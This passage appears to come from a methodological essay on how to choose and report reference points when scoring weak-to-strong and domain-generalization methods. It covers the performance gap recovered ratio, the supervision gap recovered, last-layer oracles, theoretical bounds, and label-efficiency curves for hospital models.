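The ceiling depends partly on the training method. Burns and colleagues describe it as intuitively "everything the strong model knows", but in their own results it differed by ten points between two ways of training the same pretrained model on correct labels. On a subset of the language tasks, fine-tuning the whole network gave an average of 82%, while training a linear classifier on its frozen features gave 72%.

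In the chatbot task, an added training step first taught the student to predict the text of the conversations without seeing people's preferences. The step also helped models trained on correct labels, so the ceiling model received it too. The performance gap recovered (PGR) still rose by approximately 10–20%.

Oracle model selection can inflate this ratio too. On the language tasks, choosing the student's checkpoint by its accuracy on correct labels raised the PGR by 10 percentage points compared with choosing it by agreement with the weak labels. Burns and colleagues call selecting on correct labels "cheating" and do not count it as a valid method.

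### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, studied a related problem. Experts can label easy questions reliably but make more mistakes on hard ones, so it would be useful if a model could learn from easy questions and then answer hard ones. Their "supervision gap recovered" (SGR) is

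(easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised).

All three scores are accuracies on hard questions. The upper reference comes from a model given hard examples with correct answers, and the lower one comes from the same model given no examples.

The lower reference differs from that of Burns and colleagues because Hase and colleagues found that a large model without any examples can do much better than a small trained one. When it does, measuring from the small model credits training with what the large model could already do. Suppose a weak supervisor scores 60%, the untrained large model 75%, the student 76% and the ceiling 80%. The PGR is 16/20, or 80%, but training closed only 1/5, or 20%, of the gap between the untrained large model and the ceiling. Something like this happened on the chess puzzles, where some students with much weaker supervisors scored below the same model without fine-tuning.

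In the main experiments, the researchers put eight or ten solved examples into the prompt of Llama-2-70b, an open language model. They estimated an SGR between 70% and 100% on every dataset, but some of these estimates are very imprecise.

| Dataset | Easy examples | Hard examples | SGR on hard questions | SGR on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 0.96 ± 0.10 | 1.00 ± 0.09 |
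| MMLU (science and mathematics) | High school | College | 0.97 ± 0.59 | 1.00 ± 0.27 |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 1–2 reasoning steps | 4–5 steps | 0.72 ± 0.93 | 0.87 ± 0.32 |
| GSM8k (word problems) | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 0.79 ± 0.60 | 0.98 ± 0.39 |

*Supervision gap recovered, with 95% confidence intervals, from Hase and colleagues.*

The interval for hard StrategyQA questions runs from −0.21 to 1.65, which includes both no benefit from easy examples and a much larger benefit than from hard ones. Hase and colleagues call the results statistically significant, but the p-values for hard MMLU and StrategyQA questions are both 0.079. The test also only checks whether the ratio differs from zero, and showing that it does is much weaker than showing that easy examples are nearly as good as hard ones. The ARC result supports the stronger claim well, and the result for all MMLU questions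 also supports it, though less precisely.

The ratio also depends on how much the easy and hard data differ in difficulty. On college-level test questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap, and third-grade ones recovered 57%.

### Upper references that were noisy or beaten

Papers on weak-to-strong training still use the PGR and often treat the ceiling as a limit. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same definition. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) takes a high PGR as evidence that training has extracted the model's full potential. The theoretical analysis in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also treats the ceiling as the upper limit.

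The limit is doubtful if the reference model's labels are unreliable. Hase and colleagues tested this by corrupting labels on the MMLU questions, with an error rate twice as high in the hard training data as in the easy data. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on easy data gave better accuracy on hard questions than training on hard data. The SGR would then exceed 1, even though the easy questions were no more informative than before. These error rates are plausible, since they cite expert accuracy of at most 72% on a set of graduate-level science questions.

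*Weakly Supervised Ephemeral Gully Detection In Remote Sensing Images* (2025) uses aerial and satellite images to find channels that runoff has cut into farmland. A model trained on existing "ground truth" labels should have been the upper reference, but it did not outperform the best of the vision-language models that supplied the weak labels. The gap between that vision-language model and the reference would therefore be zero or negative. The paper attributes the poor result to errors in the existing labels, and its evaluation uses newly produced ones.

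The reference can also be too weak to leave a meaningful gap. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid when the weak supervisor beats the strong ceiling, and leaves those entries blank. But it reports PGR on GSM8K word problems, where one strong ceiling has an accuracy of only 7.4%. The gap cannot exceed 7.4 points, so each point of accuracy changes PGR by at least 13.5 percentage points. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) finds that differences in PGR between weak supervisors offer no meaningful insight, and relies on test accuracy in its main text.

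*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that the strong student model's existing knowledge limits its performance after training. It examines how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% after learning from a supervisor with 70%, and considers the possible explanation that each model knows things the other does not. If so, the student also gains knowledge from the supervisor, and a high PGR need not mean that training drew out only what the student already knew.

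The performance gap recovered (PGR) can be negative when the domain changes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that students did worse than their weak supervisors on 11 of the 19 types of image corruption in ImageNet-C, giving a negative PGR. This means the weak labels failed to bring out the larger model's abilities, but the ratio alone does not show whether the shift would also have harmed a student trained on correct labels.

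*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) separates these two effects for reward models, which predict which answers people prefer. Its upper reference is a strong model trained on correct labels from the test domain, in other words a test-only oracle. The student's distance from the oracle is the sum of two parts:

[test-only oracle − transferred model with correct labels] + [transferred model with correct labels − student with weak labels].

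Both bracketed comparisons use the test domain's data. With ANCHOR, the best training method, the total distance averaged 5.45 points. The first bracket accounts for 5.22 of these, leaving 0.23 for the weak labels. Three alternatives had total distances of 6.27, 6.37 and 8.05 points, and the same subtraction leaves 1.05, 1.15 and 2.83. A reader who saw only the totals might think ANCHOR was little better than two of its competitors, although it removed most of the loss that better use of weak labels could remove.

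When the training and test domains were the same, ANCHOR's students scored 0.11 points above the strong reference on average. A lead this small is best treated as a tie, but it still puts a ratio above 1.

### Rules for reporting the ratio

The raw scores should come first, with their spread over repeated runs, because a reader can calculate the ratio from them but not the reverse. The scores also show immediately whether the oracle beat the baseline.

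Any statement of the ratio should identify both references by how they were trained, as in "7% of the gap between ERM and a test-only oracle", because "7% of the gap" alone could refer to any of the comparisons above. If the method uses extra data, a better starting network or a different selection rule, the paper should also state whether the baseline and the oracle had the same advantage.

The ratio needs its own confidence interval, because errors in all three scores affect it. Hase and colleagues calculated theirs with a block bootstrap. They trained on five different samples of examples and recorded each resulting model's answers in a table, with test questions as rows and training runs as columns. They then resampled rows and columns with replacement, recalculated the ratio and repeated this 100,000 times. Each time, they used the same resampled questions for all three models, so a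 hard set of questions lowered all three scores together. They resampled the training runs separately for each model. If the resampled gap between oracle and baseline is often close to zero or negative, it is better to report the differences in score instead of the ratio.

A researcher who tests a method on several datasets should report the scores for each one, including those where the ratio is undefined or the method failed. If the measure is the same for every dataset, the researcher can summarise the results by dividing the total gain by the total gap.

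For CORAL at a mean flip rate of 0.5, such a report would give AUROCs of 0.865 for ERM, 0.872 for CORAL and 0.963 for the test-only oracle, with standard deviations of 0.012, 0.010 and 0.006 over five repetitions. It could add that CORAL closed 7% of the gap between ERM and the oracle (approximate 95% interval −6% to 21%).

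## Choosing a reference point that fits the question

CORAL closed only 7% of the gap to the test-only oracle, but a method that ignored the corrupted label completely would have closed only about 14%. The test-only oracle is the right reference for a hospital in the South that could train its own model, but not for a researcher who wants to know whether CORAL had stopped using the cue. Answering that question and several others requires references that the usual results table does not contain.

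### What stable features alone can achieve

A researcher can build a cue-ignoring reference by removing the cue from the inputs, training with ERM on the training domains as before, and scoring the model on the same test-domain data as the other models. Two examples are Arjovsky and colleagues' greyscale model, which reached 73.0% on Coloured MNIST, and ERM on the unaltered intensive-care records.

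Greyscale images make a good reference because discarding colour removes the whole cue and nothing else. Most cues are harder to separate. For example, when patients' sex was withheld, their height and weight probably still contained traces of it. Blacking out the chest tubes in X-rays would also hide the lung tissue behind them, and the black patches would still show which patients had tubes.

A more serious limit is that the researcher has to know the cue. Nobody has a full list of the domain-specific cues in PACS or PadChest, so nobody can train this reference there. The balancing method of Li and colleagues is a partial substitute because it learns from the training domains which features to balance. On Coloured MNIST, it brought ERM to within about three points of the greyscale model in the reversed domain. On two other datasets with the same pattern of agreement rates, it raised ERM's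 accuracy in the reversed domain from 13.8% to 73.3% for DSprites, which shows simple shapes, and from 16.8% to 61.0% for a dataset made from the CelebA photographs of faces.

Balancing can find a cue only if the cue's relation to the label differs between the training domains. If chest tubes accompanied collapsed lungs equally often in every training hospital, the method would not balance them, and the supposed reference would still rely on them.

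### Whether the features or the classifier is at fault

An image network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and a linear last layer turns the features into a class. A model can fail on the test domain because its features lack the information needed there, or because its last layer assigns the wrong classes even though the features are adequate. To tell these apart, a researcher can build a last-layer oracle by training the network without test-domain data, freezing everything except the last layer, and refitting that layer with test-domain labels.

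In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with ERM on the training domains of several DomainBed datasets, then refitted the last layer on labelled data from all the domains, including the test domain. The refitted network's accuracy was about 10 to 15 points above the state of the art. It was usually close to the accuracy of a network trained end to end on all the domains, and sometimes higher, although on a few domains it was about five points lower.

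A network with enough features might allow a good last layer for almost any task, so they repeated the procedure on the pretrained features, without fine-tuning on the training domains. Accuracy was not reliably good. They conclude that ERM may already learn sufficient features, and that the bottleneck is finding a last layer that works in a new domain.

Their own attempt to find one is DARE, which rescales the features of each training domain so that all the domains have the same covariance, and then fits one last layer to them. For the test domain, it uses the average of the training domains' rescalings. Compared with an ordinary last layer on the same features, DARE raised average accuracy by 3.2 points on Office-Home, 2.3 on DomainNet and 1.0 on PACS, and lowered it by 0.2 on VLCS. Better last layers are therefore possible without test-domain labels, but the ones found so far achieve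 only a small part of the improvement that those labels give.

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, use last-layer oracles to divide a model's test-domain error into parts. Let e_train be the transferred model's error in its training domains and e_test its error in the test domain. On the frozen features, let e_own be the lowest test-domain error that any last layer can reach, and e_shared the test-domain error of the last layer that does best on the training and test domains together. Then

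e_test = e_train + (e_own − e_train) + (e_shared − e_own) + (e_test − e_shared).

Each difference points to a different fault:

- If e_own − e_train is large, the features do not separate the classes in the test domain.
- If e_shared − e_own is large, they do separate them, but no single last layer suits both the training domains and the test domain.
- If e_test − e_shared is large, a suitable last layer exists and training did not find it.

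Galstyan and colleagues first trained networks from random weights on the Camelyon17 tumour images. For the better models, the largest source of error at an unseen hospital was that the features separated the classes poorly. They then froze the features of a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels on ImageNet photographs and trained only the last layer.

| Model | Error at the validation hospital | Error at the test hospital |
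|---|---|---|
| Whole network trained from random weights | 16.4 | 28.7 |
| Frozen features, last layer trained with ERM | 13.8 | 7.7 |
| Frozen features, ERM without weight decay | 9.7 | 7.0 |
| Frozen features, last-layer oracle | 12.3 | 6.2 |

*Error in per cent on Camelyon17, from Galstyan and colleagues. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights.*

At the test hospital, the better of the two ERM last layers was 0.8 points worse than the oracle, so fitting the last layer better could gain little with these features. Most of the improvement over the original network came from changing the features, though the architecture changed too.

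At the validation hospital, a last layer trained without that hospital's data beat the oracle by 2.6 points, although the table in the paper describes the oracle's score as a lower bound on the error. Galstyan and colleagues explain that they estimated the best last layer with logistic regression, which may not find it. Like λ in the Ben-David bound, e_own and e_shared are minimums over a family of models, and a trained model can only put an upper limit on them. (The paper's text and table also disagree on whether the oracle's figures are e_own or e_shared.)

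Like other oracles, a last-layer oracle uses test-domain cues. If a network's features on Coloured MNIST record both shape and colour, a last layer fitted only to the test domain would learn the reversed colour rule, as a test-only oracle does. Freezing the features stops the network from learning new cues, but the last layer can still reweight existing ones.

Galstyan and colleagues' version of Coloured MNIST probably shows the same effect. Each domain has its own set of colours, one for each digit, so a model that has seen labels from that domain can identify the digits by colour alone. For most methods, the error in an unseen domain was above 80%, yet e_own was close to zero. The features may have captured the shapes of the digits, but a last layer that matched the new colours to the digits would give the same result.

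Measurements by Rosenfeld and colleagues also suggest that different domains need different last layers. They fitted a last layer to each VLCS domain separately and compared the weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction. The average similarities were between 0.20 and 0.44. This is limited evidence, because many domains had fewer images than the network had features, so quite different last layers could have fitted the same domain equally well.

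### What any learner could achieve without test-domain data

Proving that no learner could achieve a given accuracy requires assumptions about how the domains are related. Training models cannot replace such a proof, because a trained model can only show that an accuracy is achievable.

In *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022) assume that the training and test domains are independent draws from one distribution over domains. They also assume covariate shift, meaning the inputs may vary between domains but the probability of each label given the input does not. A learner receives m labelled examples from each of n domains. Its excess error is its average error over new domains minus the average error of the best single model in its model family.

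They prove that ERM's excess error is at most of the order of

1/√(mn) + 1/√n,

and that every learner has an excess error of at least this order on some problem that satisfies the assumptions. More data from the same domains reduces only the 1/√(mn) term, so a learner also needs more domains.

They find a similar match between ERM and the best possible learner under two stricter assumptions. The first limits the distance between any two domains. The second requires every input that can occur in one domain to be possible in all of them, with a bounded ratio of densities. Under the second, the 1/√n term disappears, and plenty of data from a single domain can be enough if the family contains a model with low error. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, also by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, shows that ERM is also the best possible learner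 in the worst case when test distributions reweight known subgroups, though it may need added noise.

Gouk and colleagues conclude that no method can substantially outperform ERM in these settings. However, if the complexity terms in their formulas fall with the square root of the sample size, the upper bound for ERM is about ten times the lower bound for all learners, so the proof does not exclude a method with a tenth of ERM's guaranteed excess error. The theorem's covariate-shift assumption is a more important limitation. Coloured MNIST violates it because the same red image has different label probabilities in different domains. The theorem therefore does not apply there, and specialised methods beat ERM by a wide margin.

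Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, ask how many domains a learner needs if each supplies unlimited data. They construct a family of problems in which all domains share the same M possible inputs and differ in their labels. For every learner, the excess error in the worst case is at least

c · min[(M − 1)/(nh), √((M − 1)/n)].

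Here c is an unspecified constant, and h, between 0 and 1, measures how consistently the domains agree. Halving this limit takes about twice as many domains when they agree well, and four times as many when they hardly agree.

They also trained nine methods on versions of Coloured MNIST with up to 192 training domains. For each training domain, they randomly drew a rate between 0 and 1 at which colour agreed with the label. In the test domain the rate was 0.5, so colour carried no information about the label, and both an ideal test-only oracle and an ideal cue-ignoring reference would score 75%.

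| Training domains | ERM | IRM | MLDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0 | 55.0 | 67.4 |
| 10 | 72.3 | 66.9 | 72.7 |
| 48 | 73.9 | 72.2 | 74.1 |
| 192 | 74.4 | 72.9 | 74.6 |

*Test-domain accuracy in per cent, averaged over five random seeds, with models selected on training-domain data. MLDG holds out some of the training domains at each step to imitate a shift.*

With 192 domains, ERM came within a point of the best possible score without any special treatment of the colour cue. The benchmark's design helped ERM, because colour agreed with the label in about half of the domains and disagreed in the other half, so colour was nearly useless for predicting the label in the pooled data. Hospitals may not be balanced in this way. If most of them share a misleading cue, adding more hospitals like them will not average it out.

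Wang and colleagues go too far when they attribute the failures on the original Coloured MNIST to its having only two training domains and say that their theorem predicts the failure of future algorithms there. Balanced training reached 69.7% with the same two domains. The theorem concerns the worst possible distribution over domains, which need not resemble a particular dataset. It also requires at least as many training domains as the VC dimension of the model family, and no dataset in DomainBed has nearly that many for a neural network.

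The domain shattering dimension of Dwork and colleagues is the size of the largest set of domains in which a model's success in some is no evidence that it will succeed in the others. It gives a finer count because it depends on which domains can occur as well as on the model family. Up to logarithmic factors, it determines how many randomly drawn domains a learner needs. For a model family with VC dimension d, it is at most about d log(1/α), where α is the gap between the error rates that count as success and failure. It is 1 if all the domains are similar enough.

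This result concerns an acceptable error in nearly every new domain, while Gouk and colleagues consider the average error over domains. The difference matters to hospitals, because a model with an average error of 25% could be perfect at three quarters of them and always wrong at the others. However, the per-domain result assumes that some model in the family succeeds everywhere.

*Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) does not assume that domains are drawn at random. Its motivating case is a rural population whose diagnoses depend on models from large, well-funded hospitals. An adversary may choose both the k training domains and the test domain, so no learner can guarantee a low error. For example, if all the large hospitals treated identical populations, their data would reveal nothing about a very different population.

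They therefore compare the learner with the models that the training data have not ruled out. The strict benchmark contains every model with an error of at most β in all k training domains. The learner must do almost as well in any test domain as the worst model in this set. The relaxed benchmark also includes models that exceed β in a small fraction γ of the training domains. Suppose some model has an error of at most α, smaller than β, in every training domain. Then, up to logarithmic factors and for a fixed chance of failure, the learner needs in the worst case a total of about

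- β/(β − α)² · kd labelled examples for the strict benchmark
- β/(β − α)² · d/γ labelled examples for the relaxed one.

With 1,000 training domains and γ = 1%, relaxing the benchmark reduces the requirement tenfold, but the guarantee is weaker because the worst model in a larger set may be worse. The theorem for the relaxed benchmark requires γ to be between 1/k and 1/4, inclusive, so it does not apply when there are only three training domains.

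Coloured MNIST shows how weak such a guarantee can be. Classifying by shape gives an error of 25% in both training domains, while classifying by colour gives 10% in one and 20% in the other. Any threshold β on training error that admits the shape rule also admits the colour rule. The colour rule misclassifies 90% of the test images, so a learner with 90% test error would still satisfy the guarantee.

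None of these results gives an accuracy that a researcher could add to a table for PACS or PadChest. The bounds contain unknown constants or complexities, and the domains in PACS, such as cartoons and sketches, are not a random sample from a distribution over domains. For a flexible network with three training domains, the formulas of Gouk and colleagues imply that every learner has an excess error of at least 25 points on some problem, while the upper bound for ERM can be as high as 100 points. Both figures are for the worst problem that the assumptions allow. PACS may be much easier, or may violate the assumptions.

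### How many local labels transfer is worth

A more practical question for a hospital may be how many of its own X-rays it would have to label to do without a public model. The crossing point is that number if the hospital is choosing only between the public model and one trained purely on local data. A single number is not enough if the hospital can also fine-tune the public model on its own labels.

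A researcher can plot test-domain accuracy against the number of test-domain labels for two models. The first trains on those labels without using the training domains, and the second starts from the transferred model and continues training on the same labels. The first model may start from general pretrained weights, as long as the transferred model also started from them.

To make the points comparable, the researcher fixes one scoring set and draws increasingly large subsets from the remaining labelled data, with each subset containing the previous one. Sizes such as 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 suit a logarithmic axis. Small subsets give noisy results, so several independent draws are needed. Labels used to tune hyperparameters count towards the total, because the hospital pays for them too.

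The earlier example of a public model with an error of 13% shows how to read the curves. Suppose starting from this model is always worth 10,000 extra local labels. Fine-tuning it on m labels then gives an error of 10% + 3/√(m + 10,000), while training from scratch on m labels gives 10% + 3/√m.

| Local labels | From scratch | Fine-tuned public model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 87.0% | – |
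| 2,500 | 84.0% | 87.3% | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 87.0% | 87.9% | 0.9 |
| 40,000 | 88.5% | 88.7% | 0.2 |
| 90,000 | 89.0% | 89.1% | 0.1 |

*Calculated accuracies in the worked example.*

The horizontal distance between the curves is the number of labels that transfer saves, which is 10,000 throughout by assumption. The vertical distance is the gain in accuracy, which almost disappears as the number of labels grows. Comparing the two models only at 90,000 labels would therefore suggest that transfer hardly matters, although transfer would still save a hospital with 2,500 labels from labelling 10,000 more. Real curves need not stay a constant horizontal distance apart, and they could even cross if the transferred model had learned cues that further training did not remove.

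Even a curve for the last layer alone can be informative. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), which proposes averaging the weights of several networks, includes a test of this kind on Office-Home. The researchers trained the networks on the clipart, product and photo domains, then refitted the last layer on part of the art domain.

With ERM's features, accuracy on art was 62.9% with no art labels, 68.0% with labels for 20% of the domain and 74.7% with labels for 80%. Labels for the first 20% added 5.1 points, and labels for the next 60% added another 6.7. Averaged networks gave better features for refitting than ERM did, so the value of transfer depends on the training method of the transferred model.

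These figures qualify a claim by Rosenfeld and colleagues, who infer from their last-layer oracle that a small amount of test-domain data should be enough for excellent performance. They trained the oracle on 80% of the test domain, so they did not test whether a small amount is enough. On the art domain, 20% of the data gave less than half the improvement that 80% did.

*Rural Readiness* proves a more pessimistic result about small samples. In the worst case, labelled examples from the test domain do not reduce how much training-domain data a learner needs until there are about d/ε² of them, where ε is the permitted extra error. That many examples are roughly enough to train a model on the test domain alone. The art domain is evidently easier than this worst case, since a modest number of labels improved a transferred model. But the theorem shows that fine-tuning on a few labels is not guaranteed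 to help in general, so a hospital should measure the curve on its own data.

### Questions and their references

| Question | Reference | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| How well would a locally trained model do? | Test-only oracle with as many labels as the deployer can afford | What a model without those labels could achieve |
| Is the test domain harder in itself? | Test-only oracle as a control | Whether its remaining errors come from noisy labels, missing inputs or too little data |
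| Can one model do well in every domain? | All-domain oracle, scored on each domain separately | Whether the training domains alone are enough to find that model |
| What would a better choice among trained models gain? | Oracle model selection with a limit on queries | Whether any rule could make that choice without test-domain labels |
| What can stable features alone achieve? | Cue-ignoring reference | The effect of cues that nobody has identified |
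| Are the features or the classifier at fault? | Last-layer oracle | Whether the useful features are stable, or whether a learner could find the last layer without test-domain labels |
| What could any learner achieve without test-domain data? | Minimax and sample-complexity limits | The best achievable accuracy on a particular dataset |
| How many local labels is transfer worth? | Accuracy curves from scratch and with fine-tuning | The value of transfer at another hospital or from another starting model |
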